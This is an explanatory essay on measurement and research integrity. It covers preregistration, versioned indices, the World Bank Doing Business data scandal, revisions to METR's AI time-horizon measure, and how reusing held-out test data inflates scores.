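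The experiment used 20 models and 11 configurations on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, a dishonest researcher wants to find AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the second, the researcher wants food diaries to show fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days. When a configuration produced the false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 74 per cent of cases for the first task and 73 per cent for the second. In a preregistered test on a newly released model, six out of seven failed.

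The diary figure may slightly overstate how well the method works. Thomas and colleagues counted 53 per cent as a false effect, although 59 per cent was needed for statistical significance, so some of these effects may have been small fluctuations that would have disappeared anyway. About a quarter of the false effects carried over to the new model, perhaps because models share some biases, which waiting for a new model cannot remove.

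### Departing from the plan

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) argues that a strict reading of preregistration can also lock researchers into a faulty analysis and produce invalid conclusions. In practice, researchers often don't follow their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (2021) examined 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* and found that 25 had departed from their plans. Only one study disclosed every departure. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, 28 per cent of the papers checked had either followed their plan or disclosed all the changes.

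These figures do not show that the researchers were tuning their analyses. *Comparing dream to reality* argues that following a deficient plan would be bad statistical judgement. Maziarz cites Daniël Lakens's view that departures from a plan can improve a study, for example after an unforeseen event or when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. An undisclosed departure misleads readers, because they believe they are looking at the planned analysis.

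Suppose the hospital's laboratory replaces its creatinine machine halfway through the study, and the new one reads 10 per cent higher. Under the original plan, the score would flag more patients in the second half for no medical reason. The analysts can correct the readings, preferably choosing the correction before they learn who died, and report the hit rate with and without it. If the hit rate is 68 per cent as planned and 71 per cent with the correction, the board can see that the verdict depends on the correction.

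Disclosing a change lets readers judge whether the reason for it had anything to do with the result. However, Rubin's argument about severity implies that disclosure does not restore a known false positive rate.

### Searching before the plan

Maziarz's objection applies even to a perfect plan that everyone follows. Journals reward novelty, and results often depend on small details of design and analysis. Researchers can therefore use their knowledge of a field to preregister the design most likely to give a publishable answer, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". A drug company might enrol only the patients most likely to benefit, or compare its drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the side effects. Once a positive finding is published, other teams may look for designs that contradict it, which could produce a literature of careful, preregistered studies that disagree.

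Pre-hacking differs from ordinary tuning. If a drug does nothing under any design, each properly preregistered test still has a 5 per cent false positive rate, however the team chose it. Twenty teams running one test each would produce about one false positive, and a complete registry would also show the other nineteen attempts. Maziarz accepts that ideal preregistration keeps p-values accurate.

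The harm comes when different designs measure real but different effects. A drug may help the patients the company selected, and readers may wrongly assume it helps everyone. Similarly, a company that knows its risk score works best on older patients could preregister a trial with nobody under 70. The trial would then give an accurate hit rate for the wrong population.

Maziarz has good evidence that results are fragile, but less evidence that researchers deliberately exploit this fragility when writing plans. He suggests multiverse analysis as a partial remedy, since it would show how much the answer depends on the design. Readers can also compare the patients named in the plan with those they care about.

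### Preregistering predictive models

Researchers who build predictive models usually test them on data they have set aside, but they can still choose what to predict, and how to score it, after seeing what works. Hofman and colleagues propose a two-phase plan to limit this.

Before training any model, the researcher records the question, outcome, inputs, test data, exclusions, metric and baselines. At this stage, the researcher may look at each variable separately but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. The researcher can then train and tune the model freely, since tuning it on training data does not bias the final test. Before opening the test data, the researcher records the final model and its settings, any earlier access to the test data and any changes to the original plan.

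Hofman and colleagues tried the template on six doctoral students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in American teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables. Several had to be reminded to commit to a choice. One student wanted to register both a classification and a regression, which would have left the choice between them open. Another came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values during training but kept to the plan.

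Afterwards, the researchers asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three of the six described going back to the test data, which could make the next score misleading unless they reported it. Five saw benefits in the template. The trial was small and had no comparison group, so it shows how researchers use such a plan but not whether it makes published scores more accurate.

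Some researchers already work in a similar way. In *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026), a study of three models of gene activity, they fixed the labels, data splits and thresholds before testing the first model, then tested each model once under the same rules. But AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) argued that they should. The paper acknowledges that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful.

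A two-phase plan also does not make the chosen metric a good one. A team could preregister the easy version of the re-post question, follow the plan exactly, and still give a misleading picture of how predictable popularity is.

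## Versioned parameters and comparable scores

A preregistered plan covers one study, but a hospital may use a risk score for ten years, and no plan written at the start will suit all ten. The laboratory may replace its equipment, or doctors may find a third blood value that predicts death better than lactate or creatinine. Statistical offices have the same problem when they measure consumer prices, because households stop buying some goods and start buying others. A test for AI systems is no longer useful once the best systems pass nearly every item.

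If the hospital changes its formula and continues the same graph, nobody can tell whether a higher average score means sicker patients or a different formula. To prevent this, the hospital names each complete set of encoding choices, freezes it, and reports every score with the name of its version. Any difference between two years scored under the same version is then due to the patients or chance. If the same patients get different scores under two versions, the change in encoding choices caused the difference.

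### What a version freezes

A version has to fix everything that could change a score without any change in the world:

- the items, such as blood tests, survey questions or test tasks, and the rules for leaving cases out
- the weights and the formula that combines the items
- the cut-offs
- the code, including the software that runs a test, since two programs may treat a missing value differently
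- the data vintage, meaning the date of the copy of the data behind the score

People often forget the vintage of the data. If a clerk corrects 30 old lactate readings in June, last year's average may change even though the formula hasn't. If a July report then compares this year's average with last year's published figure, the two numbers come from different vintages.

Whoever revises a measure should give its users the reason for each change, along with old and new scores for the same cases so that they can see its effect. Users also need a way to compare new scores with past ones. The best way is back-casting, which means recomputing earlier years under the new method. If the old records lack something the new method needs, the alternative is a chain link. A hospital, for example, would score one year under both versions, then join the series by using the old version for changes up to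 that year and the new version for changes after it.

### A re-weighting that reverses a trend

Suppose a city rates its hospitals with an index made of two scores out of 100. Version 1 gives infection control a weight of 0.7 and waiting times a weight of 0.3. Patients complain that waiting times should count for more, so version 2, used the next year, changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. Between the two years, one hospital improves from 80 to 82 on infection control and from 50 to 54 on waiting times.

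| Weights | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 71.0 | 73.6 | +2.6 |
| Version 2 | 62.0 | 65.2 | +3.2 |
| Version 1, then version 2 | 71.0 | 65.2 | −5.8 |

The bottom row shows what the city would publish if it changed the weights without disclosing it. The index falls by 5.8 points, although the hospital improved on both things it measures. Back-casting replaces the earlier score of 71.0 with 62.0 and shows a rise of 3.2 points. A chain link keeps the 71.0 and adds the 3.2, for a linked score of 74.2 in year 2.

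The amount of the 5.8-point fall attributed to the new weights depends on which change is applied first. If the weights change and the hospital then improves, the weights contribute −9.0 points and the hospital +3.2. In the other order, the hospital contributes +2.6 and the weights −8.4. Both are correct, so a claim that a revision "accounts for" some number of points should state which version of the weights it used to measure the hospital's real change.

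A chain-linked index can also drift. Suppose infection control rises from 80 to 90 under version 1, then drops back to 80 under version 2, while waiting times stay at 50 throughout. The rise adds 7 points but the drop removes 4, so the index ends 3 points higher even though both of the hospital's scores are the same as at the start. Back-casting doesn't have this problem, because it applies one set of weights to every year.

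Versioning also cannot settle a disagreement about what matters. If the infection control score had risen to 84 while the waiting time score fell to 46, version 1 would show an improvement of 1.6 points and version 2 a decline of 0.8. The city would have to decide which weights better reflect its priorities.

### Chile's fall in the Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 economies each year by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It averaged ten indicators, such as the time and cost of registering a firm, each scored from 0 to 100. Governments designed reforms around the ranking, and Rwanda had a ministry for improving its rank.

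Chile ranked 34th in the 2014 report, 41st in 2015, 48th in 2016, 57th in 2017 and 55th in 2018, according to BusinessLIVE (2018). The fall coincided with the second presidency of Michelle Bachelet, a socialist. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile in the *Wall Street Journal*. He said the decline came from changes in method and might reflect the political motives of Bank staff.

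In *Doing Business*, a post on his own site, Romer then recalculated the rankings with a fixed method, having decided in advance to use every variable that was available for all five reports. Under this method, Chile fell by 5 places instead of 21. He warned that other fixed methods would give different ranks. In his own figures, for example, Chile rose between the 2017 and 2018 reports under the Bank's method, which did not change that year, but fell under his.

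*Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, by Sandefur and Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, compared the official ranks from 2006 to 2018 with a reconstruction that held the method and the sample of countries constant. In the official ranks, Chile fell during Bachelet's first term, rose under her conservative successor and fell again when she returned. Chile's rank moved much less in the reconstruction. For most other countries, the gap between the two rankings was much smaller.

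Romer withdrew the political charge within days, writing that he had seen no sign that anyone had manipulated the numbers, and he soon left the Bank. Sandefur and Wadhwa also doubted there was a plot. But Romer's retraction was about motives, and his calculation did not depend on them.

The World Bank (2018) replied that it treated all countries equally and had designed the method "with no single country in mind". Shanta Devarajan, who directed the Bank's development economics department, added in the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018) that the changes were improvements. Outside reviewers had asked for broader indicators in 2013, and the Bank had consulted academics, governments and its own board before adding measures such as the reliability of electricity. The Bank discouraged comparing ranks across a change of method.

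That is a good defence of the new method, but it does not show whether Chile got worse. Warnings against comparing ranks were also unlikely to work when the Bank compared them in its own publicity.

### What the 2018 audit could check

The Bank commissioned an outside audit. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, traced the 2015 to 2017 scores of Chile and 12 other economies to the original questionnaires and found that every score they checked followed from the survey answers and the method in force. They asked staff about each change of method and always got a reasonable justification. They concluded that nobody had manipulated Chile's scores.

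Morck and Shou were much less happy with the changes as a whole. Each change improved an indicator, but together they made the index less useful, which Morck and Shou call a "fallacy of composition". When the Bank changed its method, it usually published old and new scores for only one earlier year, so according to the audit, data from years further apart could not be compared.

One year of overlap is enough for a chain link, though, and the audit contains the figures to make one:

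| Report | Chile, that year's method | Chile, next year's method | Average economy, that year's method | Average economy, next year's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 72.8 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| 2015 | 71.9 | 70.9 | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| 2016 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 60.5 | 60.2 |

In the first column of scores, Chile loses 1.6 points in two years. When each change is measured under a single method, Chile gained 0.1 points (from 71.8 to 71.9) and then 0.3 (from 70.9 to 71.2). The average economy gained 1.3 points over the same two years. So doing business in Chile seems to have become slightly easier, while other countries improved faster. This agrees with Romer's finding that Chile's rank fell slightly.

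Morck and Shou also argue that the changes did not single Chile out. Over the three revisions, Chile lost only about 0.4 points more than the average economy. But a country's rank depends on its close neighbours in the table, and the world average includes many countries that could never have overtaken Chile. They also found that the gap between published and fixed-method ranks varied less for Chile than for other economies, but that test ignores direction. If the gap had widened steadily from 0 to 16 places over five reports, its standard deviation would be only about 6 places, well below the 8.8 they found for Chile. Their evidence that nobody altered the data is strong, but it doesn't show that the revisions were harmless to Chile's rank.

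Morck and Shou mainly advised the Bank to leave existing indicators alone except to fix confirmed problems, and to prefer changes that it could apply to old data. The Bank had done this once, recomputing all the earlier years when it added questions about women to its indicator on starting a business, but it didn't do so for registering property or enforcing contracts. They also suggested putting new subjects into new indicators, and publishing a separate, stable index under another name.

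A stable index also has drawbacks. It would have left out the newer measures of building quality and electricity supply, and the indicator on trade across borders, for which the Bank had written a new case study. Its scores also depend on design choices. Romer set the top and bottom of each scale at the best and worst values in the data, while the Bank used fixed endpoints. That choice alone explained most of the difference in spread between his stable scores and the Bank's.

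### India and the data vintage

In October 2017 the Bank announced that India had risen from 130th to 100th. The method had not changed in any major way between the two reports, but the Bank had revised the data. As the Center for Global Development pointed out, the 2017 report gave India a score of 55.27, which the Bank later changed to 56.05 on its website. With the revised data, India would have ranked 123rd instead of 130th, so seven of the 30 places came from comparing a new figure with an outdated one.

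The Bank's country director for India nevertheless said on television that the improvement was not an artefact of method or data. Devarajan replied that India had carried out eight reforms in a year, which was true and which his critics accepted. A rise from 123rd to 100th would still have been a success, and to report it the Bank needed only to recompute the 2017 ranks from the corrected data before writing its press release.

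### How China got back to 78th

While preparing the same report, the Bank's staff found that China would fall from 78th to 85th. China's government had been complaining about its rank, and the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what followed. It was written by a law firm that the Bank hired after staff raised concerns in 2020.

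1. On 16 October 2017 a manager approved the final report, with China at 85th, for printing.
2. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to see what would happen if China's data included Hong Kong's. China would have risen to 70th.
3. On 18 October the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. A leader of the Doing Business team then suggested a change of formula. The index used a weighted average of Beijing and Shanghai, and the team could use whichever city scored higher.
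4. By 19 October they had dropped that idea as well. The new formula raised China's score, but it also raised the scores of competing countries.
5. Team leaders then looked for individual data points in China's record that they could plausibly question. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point and its rank returned to 78th.

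The better-of-two-cities formula would have looked like a routine improvement and may have been defensible on its merits. It failed because it had to apply to all 11 large economies for which the index used two cities. Romer, in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, thinks the staff may have proposed it as passive resistance, knowing it wouldn't work. The change to the legal rights score worked because experts disagreed about the law it concerned, and that law was unique to China, so no other country's score moved.

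In June 2018, eight months after the changes to China's data, Morck and Shou described manipulation of a single country's data as "exceedingly improbable", because several departments reviewed the coding. Their audit covered the reports up to 2017, so they could not have found the changes.

Georgieva denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*, she said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She also denied asking her adviser Simeon Djankov to work on the report, but the investigators found the staff's contrary account more credible. By then she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and reaffirmed its confidence in her. Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an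 instruction.

The World Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). Its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank publishes a manual with the questions, scoring rules and data procedures, and releases detailed data so that outsiders can recompute the scores. B-READY scores regulations, public services and efficiency in practice separately, and has no overall ranking.

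Dropping the ranking probably helps most, because a one-point gain no longer moves a country up seven places in a famous table. To detect altered data like China's, an auditor needs the original survey answers and a record of who changed each entry. Recomputing the scores would not have exposed the change, because China's altered score was calculated from the altered data with the ordinary formula.

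### METR's time horizon

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that has needed revision for a different reason. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each system's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

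1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the system should succeed on 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of half-hour tasks.

By late 2025 the best systems could do most of the tasks, which left too few harder ones to estimate the systems' limits precisely. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 4.4 times the estimate. In January 2026 METR released a second version, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest.

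METR re-scored 14 of the 33 AI models in the first version. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the best systems to affect the trend. The estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two early versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Lower scores for older models and higher scores for newer ones made the trend steeper. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days under the first version to 131 days under the second.

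The new figure was within the old one's margin of error, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because the margin covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks and the two versions share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it updated the suite "without having a rigid selection criteria".

For the years before 2023, METR spliced the versions together by using the old scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 unchanged. The doubling time since 2019 was then 196 days, the same as before. A chain link would have rescaled the three old scores by the ratio between versions for models tested on both. Applying the 35 per cent fall in the earliest GPT-4's score would have lowered them and made the long trend a little steeper. However, scores for such weak models depend on tasks that take people seconds,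 and all the added tasks came from a collection of longer ones, so it's unclear whether the same ratio should apply.

### New tasks and new software

METR had also changed the software that runs the tests. To separate this from the change of tasks, it ran some models on both kinds of software, first with the old tasks and then with the new. For three models, the published horizons in minutes cover all four combinations:

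| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that most of the change came from the tasks and chance, and relatively little from the software. The old and new software gave closely matching results on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks with the old software.

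As with the hospital index, the split depends on the order of the changes. For o3, changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and changing the software then adds 3. Changing the software first removes 16 minutes, and changing the tasks then adds 41. Each of these estimates has a wide margin of error (49 to 171 minutes for o3's original 94), so the difference may be noise. Few index makers publish enough for anyone to attempt this calculation.

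### One version, several curves

In March 2026 METR found that a penalty on β in its curve-fitting program, a common technique called regularisation, had made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model's curve crosses 50 per cent near the end of the suite, where few tasks constrain it, and a shallower curve crosses later. According to METR, removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. It affected earlier models less, so it must also have slowed the trend somewhat. The 131-day figure predates this correction.

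The change log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the correction with its date, and the page keeps both versions available. But the name "Time Horizon 1.1" did not change, so a score from February and one from April may come from different code. A reader who wants to compare them needs the date as well as the version.

In the same METR analysis, fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. The analysis also exposed a defect in the standard curve, which can give a model a lower score for better results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and occasionally failed very easy tasks. When the analyst changed all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because removing the failures on easy tasks made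 the fitted curve steeper.

How much this matters depends on whether one cares about the level or the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. The change of tasks in version 1.1 moved the post-2023 doubling time by about 20 per cent, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more for the trend than the treatment of human times.

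A steady doubling time may also hide uneven progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new evaluations, which METR's staff scored and found useless. Morck and Shou's advice to give a new subject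 its own indicator suits such tasks well. A system can improve quickly at work that a program can check and slowly at work that needs judgement, and a single horizon would then depend on the mix of tasks.

### Who decides when to revise

A sceptic could say that versioning just makes tuning look respectable. Suppose the hospital's analysts draft new weights every spring, test them on the same 500 patients, and release them only if the hit rate goes up. Even if the draft is no better, keeping the higher of the two hit rates can add about 4 points by chance. After a few springs the hospital has a log of improvements, each with a stated reason and with old and new scores for the same patients, but the score may be no better at finding the patients who will die.

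The last Doing Business report used a new way of scoring the protection of minority shareholders, which a member of the team had proposed. The Bank would normally have introduced it in a later edition, after consulting governments. Machen and colleagues found that Djankov, by then a senior director, brought it forward after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He maintained that the change made the report more accurate, and it may have. But he chose the timing because of its effect on one country, and the change also altered many other countries' scores.

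Setting the criteria for revision in advance would limit this. Morck and Shou suggest that the Bank change an indicator only after published research has found a problem and an independent review has confirmed it. METR could decide, for instance, to add tasks whenever the upper bound for the best model exceeds three times the estimate. That rule would not determine which tasks to add, and version 1.1 shows that the choice of tasks can change the trend, so METR would also need a written description of the kinds of task it wants to cover and in what proportions.

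A fixed schedule would have stopped Djankov's change. Staff told the investigators that the Bank had a policy against announcing a new method and applying it in the same cycle, but nobody could produce a written rule. Schedules work less well for a subject that changes quickly. METR's suite became unreliable at the top of its range within months, and an annual revision could leave the best systems without a meaningful score for most of a year. Errors also need fixing between scheduled revisions, but that exception requires a definition of an error, or people will call every convenient change a correction. A strict definition would cover the regularisation fix, because the program was not doing what METR intended, but not a switch to a different curve.

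The most direct remedy is to decide on changes without seeing what they do to the results. Sandefur and Wadhwa doubt that the Bank's staff ever worked this way. They argue that if an innocent change had put Chile first in the world, the team would surely have looked at it again. Machen and colleagues recommended keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final. That would have mattered a great deal in 2017, because Kim's aides had the draft ranks nearly three weeks before publication.

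Blinding has limits, since anyone who adds a measure of reliable electricity can guess that rich countries will gain. Strange results can also reveal real mistakes, and a team that never looks at them will publish some of those mistakes. The team could check the results with the countries' names removed, so that they would see that one country had jumped 50 places but not which one. People who know the data well could still recognize some countries, and a senior official could still ask for the names.

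## Held-out data and what happens when it is reused

The analysts who draft new weights every spring could avoid fooling themselves by testing each draft on patients whose records they had not used to create it. Those records are held-out data, which nobody uses to choose anything about the model or the encoding before the final test.

Suppose the hospital has records of 5,000 past patients, 500 of whom died within thirty days. It splits the records at random into three sets, as machine learning researchers usually do. The analysts fit the weights on a training set of 3,000 and use a validation set of 1,000 to compare formulas, cut-offs and exclusions. After choosing one version, they score it once on the remaining 1,000, the test set.

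The winning formula's validation score will tend to be too high, because the analysts chose the formula partly for its luck on the validation patients. Its test score does not have this bias, because the test patients had no influence on which formula was chosen. Each test patient who dies has a chance of being flagged equal to the formula's true hit rate, so the test score is right on average, however many formulas the analysts tried. It still has a sampling error, which is about 5 percentage points with 100 deaths and a true hit rate of 60 per cent.

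One test set can score many formulas if the analysts fix all of them before opening it. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculate that 50,000 test images are enough to score 257,397 image classifiers, each about 76 per cent accurate, with a 95 per cent probability that every score is within 1 percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy.

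A test score can be biased if analysts revised the formula after seeing an earlier score on the same data. Suppose the formula catches 62 per cent of the deaths, but the board wants 70, so the analysts raise the creatinine weight and get 65 on the same patients. They chose the second formula because of how the first one did on those patients, so the argument for an unbiased score no longer applies. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a test set that has leaked information to the modeller can never strictly be a test set again. It recommends keeping several test sets in reserve and using each one only for validation after its first use.

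### Four hundred random guesses

To see how much reuse can inflate a score, take a case with nothing to learn. An organiser tosses a coin 10,000 times and hides the results as yes-or-no labels. Anyone may submit a list of 10,000 guesses and learn what share of them is right. An analyst does the following:

1. Submit 400 lists of random guesses. Their scores differ from 50 per cent by about 0.4 points on average.
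2. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored below half. The average list now scores 50.4 per cent.
3. For each label, take the majority vote of the 400 lists, and submit the result.

Each list is now right about any given label with probability 0.504, so the correct answer gets 201.6 of the 400 votes on average. The standard deviation is 10 votes, which puts the average 0.16 standard deviations above an even split. The majority is therefore right about 56 per cent of the time. In general, k lists and n labels give an expected accuracy of about

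1/2 + 0.32 × √(k/n),

as long as k is much smaller than n. The 0.32 is 1/π. On new coin tosses, the same method of voting would score 50 per cent.

The best single list would have scored only about 51.5 per cent. The gain from picking the best list grows with √(log k), while the gain from combining the lists grows with √k. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the lists scoring below half instead of reversing them, which would give about 54.5 per cent here.

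Ordinary work can have the same effect as an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 noise variables. The analyst took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A simple classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63 per cent on the held-out cases, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

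In the coding argument, an analyst who has learned k bits about the held-out data could have arrived at any of 2^k different analyses. Dwork and colleagues prove that the chance of a misleading result is then at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. In the coin example, the analyst used one bit from each score, namely whether it was above or below half. A defence can therefore limit the damage by making most answers reveal almost nothing about the held-out data.

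### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a program, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can use the held-out data only by submitting formulas for the program to check. The program has a threshold T, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget B.

1. Score the formula on the training set and on the held-out set.
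2. If the two scores differ by less than T, plus or minus some random noise, report the training score.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out score with fresh noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the coin-toss analyst also has a training set of 10,000 labels. Each random formula scores close to 50 per cent on both sets, so the program reports the training score 400 times, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out labels. The majority vote then scores about 56 per cent on the training set and 50 per cent on the held-out set. The gap is more than 4 points, so the program will usually report a score near 50 per cent.

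The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any one person's record. Dwork and colleagues use it to prove that the number of formulas the program can check accurately grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, n. But only formulas that overfit the training set use up the budget, and the budget must grow more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit as the method's main restriction.

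The guarantee also requires a large held-out set. With the constants in the proof, an analyst who wants 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence, needs about 7 million held-out cases for each unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use. In their simulation, looser settings prevented the overfitting with only 10,000 held-out cases, though the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. A hospital with 100 deaths in its test set could not reliably detect a 4-point gap by any method.

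### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their method for competitions, where a leaderboard shows each team's best score so far. The organiser chooses a margin, say 1 percentage point, and then:

1. Score each new submission on the held-out labels.
2. If it beats the team's best published score by more than the margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

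In the coin example, the leaderboard shows 50 per cent until a list scores above 51 per cent, which will almost certainly happen within 400 tries. The next list then has to score above about 52 per cent, four standard deviations above chance, so the analyst will probably learn nothing more.

The proof uses the same coding argument. With a margin of 1 point, a score can improve at most about a hundred times, and every other answer repeats the last one. A short message listing the improvements therefore describes the whole exchange, however many submissions there were. Blum and Hardt show that the error of the best published score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, the bound is 11 points for 400 submissions and 10,000 labels, more than the 6 points the attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The guarantee becomes useful with many thousands of submissions.

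In practice the Ladder did much better than its bound. Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a variant of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, using 4,000 labels. The variant's score was off by no more than you would expect from the luckiest of the random lists. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, and the rankings hardly changed.

With the Ladder, a team can't see how far short a failed submission fell, which is sometimes what the team most needs to know. The Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

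### ImageNet rebuilt

By the time these defences appeared, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much harm this had done. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they collected 10,000 new images from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images.

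Every classifier was less accurate on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the classifiers' ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, while that of the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2. If reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more, because their designers had had more time to adapt to the old test set.

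Recht and colleagues trace the drop to how people selected the images. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. A seemingly minor choice about data cleaning had moved the scores by more than ten points.

This doesn't prove that reuse did no harm. Newer models may be so much better at hard images that their advantage hid some overfitting. Separating the two effects requires old and new test data that differ only by chance.

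### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, has such data. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions.

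They found little sign of overfitting. In the Allstate competition, for example, competitors made 24,532 submissions on 59,657 public cases. Majority voting over that many random guesses could have added about 20 points on yes-or-no labels. Among the top tenth of the real submissions, public scores were too high by about 1 point. Such gaps were more common than chance would produce, but typically below 1 point.

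The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or non-random splits. One competition had 90 public cases, and the data in another came from only seven people. The hospital's test set, with 100 deaths, looks more like those competitions' sets than like Allstate's. The study also covered only classification, so it provides little evidence about predicting quantities such as length of stay.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the absence of overfitting as a deep surprise to those who had expected it. Researchers have offered several explanations:

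- Competitors often look only at whether they have beaten their best score. Blum and Hardt point out that such people are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.
- Models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, against 62 per cent if their errors had been independent. As with similar encodings, this leaves less room for luck.
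- Many tasks have more than two answers. Someone whose "yes" is wrong knows the answer is "no", but someone whose "terrier" is wrong learns much less.
- People forget. The attack needs all 400 scores, while a researcher may use only the last few.

Mania and colleagues think these work together. All four describe how people usually behave, and none would stop someone who set out to exploit the leaderboard.

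### Tuning everyone or tuning one

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of reuse directly. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks, with random values for settings such as the learning rate. For each of eight designs per task, they picked the best of 30 sets of values, once by validation score and once by test score.

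Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy in every case, by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2.8 on a small language task. Tuning every design on the test set inflated scores almost uniformly and changed the rank of only 2 of the 40 designs. Tuning one design on the test set and its rivals on validation data changed the rank of 18. The researchers searched at random, and warn that a method that learns from earlier results could inflate scores more.

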